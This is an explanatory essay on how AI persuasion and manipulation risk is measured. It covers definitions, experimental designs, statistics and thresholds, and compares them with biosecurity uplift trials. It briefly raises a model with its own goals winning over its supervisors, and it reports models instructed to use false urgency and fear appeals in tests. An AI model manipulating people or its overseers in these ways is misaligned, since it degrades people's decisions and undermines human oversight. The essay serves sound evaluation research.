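# How AI persuasion risk is measured, and what a superhuman persuasion threshold would mean

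## What is being measured when a model is tested for persuasion

AI persuasion risk is the possibility that someone will use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change what other people believe or do in ways that cause serious harm. The user might be a political campaign spreading false claims, a fraudster or a recruiter for a violent group. A related worry is that a model with goals of its own might win over the people who supervise it. Several developers now test for this risk before releasing a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models should always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

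Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did. Some commentators speak of "superhuman persuasion", but the phrase has no settled meaning. It could refer to a model that persuades better than an average person, one that persuades better than the best experts, or one that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Anyone testing whether a model has reached one of these levels must first decide what to measure.

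### From a stated belief to a costly action

In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform. Each American participant had an imaginary $1,000 to divide between two invented funds. One fund held the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8 per cent in a good year or lose 2 per cent in a bad one. The other held young technology companies and might gain or lose 25 per cent. Participants first said which split they thought would earn the most over five years. Most of them then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, unaware that the researchers had instructed it to argue for the risky fund with some people and the steady one with others.

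After the chat, participants divided the imaginary money again. They could also ask to meet a professional adviser about applying the plan to their own finances. Finally, they learned of an extra one-dollar bonus, which they could keep or stake on their plan, where it might double or halve.

The new split of the imaginary money is a stated belief, with no real money at stake. The request for an adviser is closer to an intention, because the participant agrees to do something later. Staking the bonus is an action that can cost the participant money. An action that is merely a nuisance, such as filling in a form, falls between an intention and a costly action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) separated intention from action. They asked people whether they wished to sign a real petition, sent those who agreed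 to another website to enter their name and email address, and counted only those who finished.

These distinctions matter because success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Across 15 versions of the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, had a similar result. With only 15 and eight data points, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Still, until a link is shown, a test that records only opinions is a poor guide to behaviour.

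Actions can be ambiguous too. A participant who asks for an adviser may be following the chatbot's advice, or may want a second opinion because the chatbot seemed pushy. A participant who stakes money on a plan shows confidence in it, whichever fund it favours.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. The Google DeepMind test is based on a taxonomy by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat persuasion as a form of influence that the target can, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish it from coercion, which uses threats or other pressure that a person cannot realistically refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances.

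Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence that the target can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the persuader causes a false belief. The chatbot in the investment test uses rational persuasion if it points out that the technology fund could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year. If it warns that the offer closes in ten minutes, when there is no deadline, it manipulates the participant by deceiving them. It can also manipulate without any falsehood, for instance by playing on a participant's guilt about not having saved enough for their children.

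El-Sayed and colleagues describe two ways manipulation can work. It can bypass reason by operating outside the person's awareness, or it can counter reason by stirring up a fear or desire that the person is aware of but that overrides their better judgement. They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to convince someone, it exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information, and it does so in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition considers the output's likely effect and does not require the model to have intended anything. This is practical because in the investment test, for instance, the intention belonged to the researchers who wrote the instructions.

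Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as the same authors admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They count even a good argument as manipulation in disguise if it is made in technical language that the listener cannot follow. Any test for manipulation therefore depends on someone's judgement about where to draw the line.

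### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can do two kinds of harm. It causes process harm by subverting a person's reasoning, and outcome harm if that person or someone else ends up worse off. Akbulut and colleagues adopt the view that manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails, while outcome harm depends on whether it succeeds and what the person then does.

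Either kind can occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a respectful process with a bad outcome, in which an AI system uses sound reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder. Conversely, a chatbot might trick a cautious pensioner into the steady fund by inventing a deadline, but the fund happens to suit the pensioner, who loses no money.

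Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically let a model seriously harm participants to see whether it could, so Akbulut and colleagues measure changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm. The proxy is imperfect because people can change their behaviour without obviously being harmed, as when a participant moved money into the steady fund or staked a dollar with a fair chance of doubling it.

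### Efficacy, propensity and willingness

Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the model, compared with a control group. If more people stake their bonus after talking with the chatbot than after reading cards about the funds, the difference measures efficacy.

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to look for eight such techniques in conversations about public policy, among them appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The tested model used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal. These rates are approximate, because the second model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of harder ones.

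Willingness is whether a model carries out a persuasive task at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, instructed models to argue for conspiracy theories and for plainly harmful acts, with another model playing the user. They recorded whether each reply attempted persuasion and ignored whether it succeeded. (They call this propensity as well, so the word needs checking from paper to paper.)

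A model can also avoid a persuasion task without openly refusing it. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) asked models to write paragraphs supporting false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. Such a model will score low on persuasion, and anyone who treats the score as a measure of ability will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model cannot persuade.

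### How to read an experiment

People's answers change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as thinking again about the question or guessing what the researchers hope to hear. To account for this, a randomised experiment randomly assigns participants either to talk with the persuasive model or to join a control group. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait. Any difference between their answers afterwards, beyond what chance would produce, was therefore caused by the conversation. The mean difference is called the average treatment effect.

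Researchers often report that effect in percentage points, a unit with two meanings. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. If agreement afterwards averaged 60 in the persuasion group and 51 in the control group, the effect would be 9 percentage points. That could result from everyone moving nine points, or from one person in ten moving ninety and the rest not moving, so it does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed their minds.

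When the outcome is yes or no, percentage points refer to a share of people. If 20 in every 100 people sign a petition after a neutral chat and 33 sign after a persuasive one, the effect is 13 points. The actual effects on signing in the two petition experiments were 12.8 and 19.7 points.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report odds ratios instead. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the investment test, 713 of the people who talked with a model instructed to manipulate staked bonus money and 431 did not, which gives odds of 1.65. In the control group, 531 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 1.09. Dividing 1.65 by 1.09 gives an odds ratio of about 1.52, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in who took part, is 1.28 to 1.81. Since the whole range lies above 1, chance alone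 is unlikely to explain the difference.

The shares who staked money were 62 and 52 per cent, a gap of ten percentage points, so an odds ratio of 1.52 here means roughly a fifth more people, not 52 per cent more. Reading odds ratios this way exaggerates larger effects even more. If half of one group acts and a fifth of the other does, the odds ratio is 4, although people in the first group are only two and a half times as likely to act.

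The choice of control group matters as much as the unit. A neutral chat contains no persuasion, so comparing a persuasive conversation with one measures the conversation's whole effect. In the investment test, the control group read cards that themselves favoured one fund, so the comparison measures how much a chatbot adds to one-sided written material. That is a harder standard, and the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

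### Thresholds, and why testers push models to their limits

Developers run these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which they commit to adding safeguards or holding the model back. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities the model would need. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn when a model might cross the real threshold before the next full assessment. The company still labels its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory.

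The company assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outside users, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. This timing makes sense because a released model holds far more conversations than people can review, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out. Also, if the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) leak or become public, others can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

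A test that finds little persuasive ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it if the testers did not try hard to bring it out. Elicitation means prompting, fine-tuning or adding tools to a model so that a test shows the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as better prompts, internet access, and generating many answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than the developer did.

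For persuasion, elicitation starts with removing the effect of refusals. Developers can do this by testing a model before its final safety training. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that academics, who work with released models, don't have this option. Testers must also find the most persuasive instructions, which depend on the outcome they care about. In the second petition experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. A developer who had tuned the model to change opinions would have underestimated its ability to get people to act.

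Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues let their model behave more aggressively towards simulated participants than they could accept with real ones. Someone with worse motives would not hold back with real people, and researchers cannot establish from experiments on volunteers how much more such a person would achieve.

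## How biological risk is tested, and where the comparison with persuasion breaks down

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, in two main ways. In the first, specialists write difficult questions about laboratory work, and researchers compare the model's score with the specialists' own. In the second, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do a harmless task. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

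A developer could try to use either method for persuasion, by comparing a model with expert campaigners or by measuring how much it helps an inexperienced campaigner. How well this would work depends partly on how well the methods work for biological risk.

### Written tests and expert scores

One common written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. The questions cover laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. In tests of this type, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Experts had 15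 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

Experts scored only 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

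Scores on other tests look similar. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model from Meta, gives the median expert's score on a 200-question test of molecular biology as 33 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open-ended questions instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people with doctorates or similar experience score 38 per cent on the biology questions. The best models of 2025 score up to 1.6 times as high, or about 61 per cent.

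"Better than an expert" therefore means less than it seems to. A model that scored 50 per cent on the virology test would more than double the experts' score but still get half the questions wrong. A specialist might notice the wrong answers, but a novice often could not. The experts' scores also understate what specialists can do at work, where they have more than half an hour and can ask colleagues.

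### From answers to tasks

Some tests give the model a task, because knowing the answer is different from doing the work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had models design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, and write code for a laboratory robot to do the joining. A program checked the results against fixed criteria. For comparison, the researchers paid biologists with programming skills to attempt the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. The 12 who tried the design task averaged 0.33 out of 1, and the nine who tried the robot task averaged 0.20. On each task, at least one model got full marks in all ten runs, not counting refusals.

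The researchers then tried the robot task with a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code, and a person passed any error messages back to the model. The robot produced DNA with the intended sequence in all three attempts.

In an uplift trial, a person uses a model to do a task. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices attempt difficult biology problems, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The novices solved all the problems on a computer (*in silico*) and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

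AISI found a comparable effect when people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. AISI's researchers also carried out some model-written instructions in a laboratory to check that the feasibility scores were valid.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Until recently, almost nobody had tested uplift in hands-on work. Earlier studies were mostly small or short. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

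In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

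The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Dividing the first share by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models cut the chance of success to about a quarter, or that they raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been.

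The trial was too small because so few people finished. At the actual completion rates, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents forecast 12 and 27 per cent.

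Partial progress is a little more informative. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the benefit is probably modest and possibly zero.

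One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice also contributed. They examined how people chose materials and a method, a step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had ended up using a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

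They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Other evidence is mixed. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success in growing cells. Any link could also exist because more motivated participants both use the model more and work harder.

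### What the biological tests leave out

No researcher may test the real harm from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and their participants practised the steps separately without joining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Rare successes also matter, because one successful attacker could do enormous damage, and a trial in which nine people finish is a poor way to measure them.

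Written tests have been most useful for ruling danger out, since a model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult experiment. Current models do so well that the tests now provide little of this reassurance. On three of four knowledge tests in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, OpenAI's model outperformed every model the group had tested before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Once a model has passed the written tests, a still higher score is little help in judging how much more dangerous it is.

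Some biological tests also have no agreed point at which a result becomes alarming. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which its newest flagship model designed and ran several weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on that test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, includes sample wording for developers who cannot obtain a human baseline. In the sample, a panel of eight experts agrees on which scores would be moderately or highly concerning, so the threshold depends on their judgement even if the score is exact.

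### The two domains side by side

The table compares what the tests in each domain have to deal with.

| Feature | Help with biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Usually exists, and a laboratory can check it | None that holds for every audience and outcome |
| Endpoint | Physical, such as living cells or a DNA sequence | A belief, or an action with an uncertain motive |
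| Response of the target | None while the attacker is doing laboratory work; society responds later | People object, ask others and hear opponents throughout |
| Stability of results | The task stays the same, but models improve | Models improve, and issues and audiences change too |
| Baseline | Internet-only novices, or specialists | A neutral chat, written material, ordinary people or expert persuaders |
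| Severe harm | Mass illness or death | Fraud, violence or distorted elections, with some cases in dispute |
| Speed of harm | Slow preparation, then possibly rapid spread | Minutes for a fraud, years for a shift in public opinion |
| What researchers may ethically test | Harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps | Mild persuasion of consenting adults |

Some of these differences are matters of degree that would shrink with larger samples, more money or better methods, but others are differences of kind and would remain however good the tests became.

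### Differences of degree

Physical and psychological endpoints differ less than they seem to. Nobody can count beliefs directly, but signatures and money are as easy to count as living cells. Biological uplift trials also depend on psychology, because the model can affect the result only through the person using it. In the laboratory trial, some participants barely used the models, and the group's confidence in them fell between weeks two and eight. More patient or more sceptical participants might have produced a different result.

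People vary in how they respond to pathogens, as they do with persuasion. The same pathogen can give one person a cough and kill another, depending on age, general health and previous infections. Biological tests avoid this problem by stopping before anyone could fall ill, but a persuasion test has to include the person the AI is trying to persuade. Researchers can respond to this variation by testing more kinds of people on more issues, which is expensive but possible.

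Results go out of date in both domains. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and within about a year newer models had stopped making some of the errors that mattered. In biology, researchers can give each new model the same test, because the answer to a good question about cells doesn't change. An argument about a tax or a war may no longer persuade people two years later because events have moved on, even if the model is the same. Persuasion researchers therefore need to repeat their experiments with new topics as well as new models.

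Biology researchers have somewhat firmer baselines, mainly because they have settled on a few. Even those are becoming artificial. To create a group with "only the internet", Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display. Their expectations about that group were also badly wrong. Persuasion researchers have more baselines to choose from, and the choice changes the result, but they could agree to report two or three standard ones.

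The speed of harm varies as much within biological risk and persuasion as between them. An outbreak may spread in weeks after years of preparation. A fraudster can empty a bank account in an afternoon, while a campaign to erode trust in elections might take a decade. People have time to notice slow harm, but there is no single event to investigate, and by the time they notice, other causes will have mixed with the model's influence.

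Ethical limits stop both kinds of test short of severe harm, but persuasion researchers have the advantage that they can try a mild version of the harm itself on thousands of consenting people. The comparison of who staked money in the investment experiment by Akbulut and colleagues covered more than 2,000 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1.3. The interval for the main result of the laboratory trial, from 0.24 to 2.62, is more than ten times as wide. A short chat costs far less than eight weeks in a laboratory, so persuasion researchers can recruit many more participants than biologists can.

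But that precision applies only to the mild version, and both domains have evidence that mild or simplified versions can mislead. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on written tasks, but were no more likely to finish the tasks in the laboratory trial. The people and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation's effect on opinions hardly predicted its effect on signing. The gap between the test and the real danger may be easier to narrow in biology, since work with a harmless stand-in can use the same techniques as work with a dangerous agent. In persuasion, getting someone to stake a dollar on an investment plan may have very little in common with getting them to join a violent group.

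### Differences of kind

The reason an experiment failed doesn't depend on who is asking. Experts may disagree about it and a grader may get it wrong, but someone can check in a laboratory, as Liu and colleagues did when they sequenced the robot's DNA.

There is no single correct answer to which message is most persuasive, because that depends on the audience and even, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with their petitions, on the outcome measured. An experiment can establish which message worked better for certain people on a certain issue, and many experiments together may reveal useful regularities. But developers can't turn these results into an answer key for marking a model's persuasive messages, as they can for its answers about virology.

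The second difference in kind is that people can resist persuasion when they learn who is behind it, whereas cells in a dish cannot react to the intentions of the person growing them. Immune systems do fight back, pathogens and hosts adapt to each other, and governments respond to outbreaks with vaccines and quarantines, but all of this happens after the stage that the biological tests cover.

People may become suspicious during a conversation, ask a friend or look up the claim, and over time they may learn to recognise a chatbot's habits. An opponent can also use the same model to argue the other side. A model that moves people nine points in an unopposed conversation might move them by two, or not at all, when a rival campaign has it too. Persuasive ability therefore depends partly on the opposition, and a larger sample of unopposed conversations would not measure that effect. A developer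 can include opposition in the test, but must decide how strong to make it, and the result will hold only for opposition of that strength.

Some severely harmful uses of persuasion differ in kind from ordinary uses, while others differ only in degree. Many of the skills that could help make a biological weapon also help make vaccines, just as a good propagandist's skills also help a public health campaign. In biology, though, people agree that the deaths a weapon causes would be bad, even if they may disagree about whether to set the threshold at a hundred deaths or a thousand.

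Fraud and incitement to violence are similar to biological risk, because victims, losses and injuries can define the harm. Political persuasion has no comparable definition of harm. If a model persuades 100,000 people to change their votes, that could be an attack on democracy or an ordinary part of it. Which it is depends on whether the model deceived them, who was using it and how far voters knew what was happening, and people with different politics will weigh those things differently. A developer could set a threshold for fraud much as it does for biology, but for elections it would first have to decide which changes of mind count as harm, and it can't settle that by experiment.

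## Why the same argument moves some people and not others

Most persuasion experiments report an average treatment effect. That average is most of what a risk assessor needs for some harms, such as a campaign to swing a national vote, which must move many people a little. But a fraudster who contacts a million people needs only a few hundred to send money and loses nothing if the rest ignore the message, so an assessor judging the risk of fraud has to know how the effect varies from person to person. Researchers use the term heterogeneity for variation in the size or direction of an effect between people, topics or places.

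### Two ways to get the same average

Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone might have moved 3 points, or 5 per cent of people might have moved 60 points while the rest didn't move.

The two cases can produce different spreads of answers. Suppose the control group's standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) is 25 points. If everyone moves 3 points, the standard deviation stays at 25. If only 5 per cent move, by 60 points each, the shifts have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 0.05 × 0.95 × 60², or 171. If people's shifts are unrelated to their starting views, the variances add up to 625 + 171 = 796, so the treated group's standard deviation would be about 28, compared with 25 for the control group.

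An unchanged spread is much less informative. In this example, the shift can't be wholly independent of the starting view, because someone who starts at 70 can't move up by 60. If the average started at 50 and the movers all went from 20 to 80, they would end up as far from 50 as they started, and the standard deviation would be 24.8. A researcher who saw that figure might conclude that everyone had moved by the same amount.

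### Why nobody can measure one person's effect

Researchers can't directly measure how much a persuasive conversation changed one person's answer, because they would need that person's answers at the same moment both with and without the conversation. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect across a group, but it doesn't show what any particular person who had the conversation would have answered without it.

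Researchers can still put bounds on individual effects. In the earlier example, 20 people in every 100 sign a petition after a neutral chat and 33 sign after a persuasive one. The simplest explanation is that the persuasive chat won over 13 people and put nobody off. But the result would be the same if it had won over 33 people who would not otherwise have signed and put off all 20 who would have. The share won over is therefore between 13 and 33 per cent, and researchers can't narrow that range from this experiment without further assumptions. For ratings on a scale, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. With standard deviations of 25 and 28 in the two groups, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 3 to 53 points.

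Some researchers ask people for their views before and after the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts each participant's first answer from their second and treats the result as an individual treatment effect. Subtracting removes lasting differences between people, which makes averages more precise. But each person's result still includes any change that would have happened without the model, and researchers can use a control group to estimate only the average of that change. If a participant moves 20 points, the model may have caused all of the shift or none of it.

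### Why differences between groups are expensive to detect

Researchers can't measure an argument's effect on each individual, so they compare groups, such as older and younger people. The comparison is sound if they randomly assign people within each group, but it requires a very large sample.

Suppose half of N people talk with the persuasive model, half are controls, and answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2σ/√N. If the sample is split into two equal groups, each group's effect rests on half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one effect from the other combines two such errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. If the difference between the groups is also half as big as the average effect, the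 researcher must cut its standard error to a quarter to detect it equally reliably. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so that takes 16 times as many people.

An experiment needs about 2,200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points, given a standard deviation of 25 and the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need about 35,000 people to have the same chance of detecting that one half of the sample moved 3.75 points and the other half 2.25.

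Small studies can also find differences that don't exist. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A few experiments produced much larger effects, some of them in the wrong direction, but the variation was no greater than expected by chance. Coppock and his colleagues point out that if journals had published only the striking results, theorists might have tried to explain what was special about those advertisements or those weeks.

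### Do people move in parallel?

Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale University, has made the fullest case that people respond to arguments in much the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) defends a weak form of this claim, that information doesn't backfire by moving some groups towards its conclusion and others away from it. Coppock concedes that the strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. Coppock found no backfire in any of the book's experiments, and argues that the size of the effect rarely differs enough between groups to matter politically.

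In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by a Republican senator proposing a flat income tax, and a control group read nothing. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised Republicans' support for the tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' support by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the senator's view, but they remained far apart.

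Coppock describes the differences in size as mild, but in the online sample the effect on Republicans was twice the effect on Democrats. The gap of 0.59 is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ten days later, Republicans retained 80 per cent of the effect and Democrats 58 per cent, so the remaining effect on Republicans was nearly three times that on Democrats. The two groups still count as moving in parallel for the question of whether argument makes polarisation worse, but a nearly threefold difference would matter to a risk assessor who wants to know which group is more exposed.

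In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), five political scientists discuss Coppock's book. John Sides asks whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. Diana Mutz notes that the same information may be new to some people and familiar to others, or may address a side of the issue that only some care about. Several of the critics also question how much of politics the theory covers. A propagandist can use group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy, but Coppock excludes them because they can move people in opposite directions. For example, news that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

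Coppock's data have another limit, which matters more for assessing risk. They show that the averages of large groups, such as parties and age groups, usually move in the same direction, but they can't show that individuals do. If the 5 per cent of people who move 60 points were spread evenly among Republicans and Democrats, both parties would move by an average of 3 points and their lines on the graph would be parallel.

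Other researchers report that effects depend on the topic and on what people already believe. The evidence on topic is fairly strong because experimenters can assign topics at random. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for an experiment with 8,587 Americans. A message written for a general audience moved support by 11.9 points on sanctions against China, 8.4 on NATO and 6.4 on digital privacy, but only 1.1 on renewable energy. Support for renewable energy was already very high, so few people had far to move. The small effect therefore doesn't show that supporters of renewable energy are harder to persuade in general.

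Claims about prior belief are harder to test. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assigned 900 people to argue one side of an issue for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. In most versions of the experiment, participants ended up agreeing more strongly with their assigned side. Their opponents' arguments may have backfired, or having to argue for a position may have hardened participants' views regardless of what the opponent said. The study can't separate these explanations because no group made the case without an opponent.

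Researchers can't assign traits such as trust and personality, so if trusting people are persuaded more, the cause may be their trust or something that goes with it, such as knowing less about the subject. Researchers can, however, vary how trustworthy a chatbot seems. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. Differences between countries, such as those Akbulut and colleagues found between the US, the UK and India, could likewise reflect culture or who joins online panels in each place.

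### Personalisation as a test of heterogeneity

If everyone responded to the same arguments, a persuader would gain nothing from knowing who was listening. Personalisation, called microtargeting in political campaigns, is therefore a practical test of whether different arguments work on different people. It is a poor test of whether some people are easier to persuade in general, because someone who believes almost any confident message doesn't need it tailored to them.

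Experiments on personalisation appear to contradict one another, partly because they compare different things. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that tailored messages had more influence than untailored ones across seven sub-studies totalling 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved, and 120 people rated which of each pair was more effective. On average, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the outgoing advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations more. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness did not.

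That design compares a message that fits the reader with one written for the opposite sort of person, so the measured difference combines the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. Without tailoring, a campaign would usually run a good generic message, but only the last of the seven sub-studies, with 297 people, used generic advertisements for comparison.

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages using between one and nine true facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, the same number of false facts, or no facts, which produced a generic message. On support for NATO, messages based on true facts moved people 5.6 points and messages based on false facts moved them 1.0, but the generic message moved them 8.4, significantly more than the correctly tailored one. Comparing only the two tailored versions would therefore have made tailoring look very effective.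 Averaged over the four issues, the effects were 4.8 points for correct tailoring, 3.1 for false tailoring and 6.2 for the generic message. Correct tailoring was not statistically distinguishable from either of the others.

So people did respond differently to different content, at least on NATO, but GPT-4 could not use those differences to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest one possible explanation, that the model wrote for a stereotype. When told that a reader was an older, religious Democrat, it may have written for a typical member of that group rather than for the actual person.

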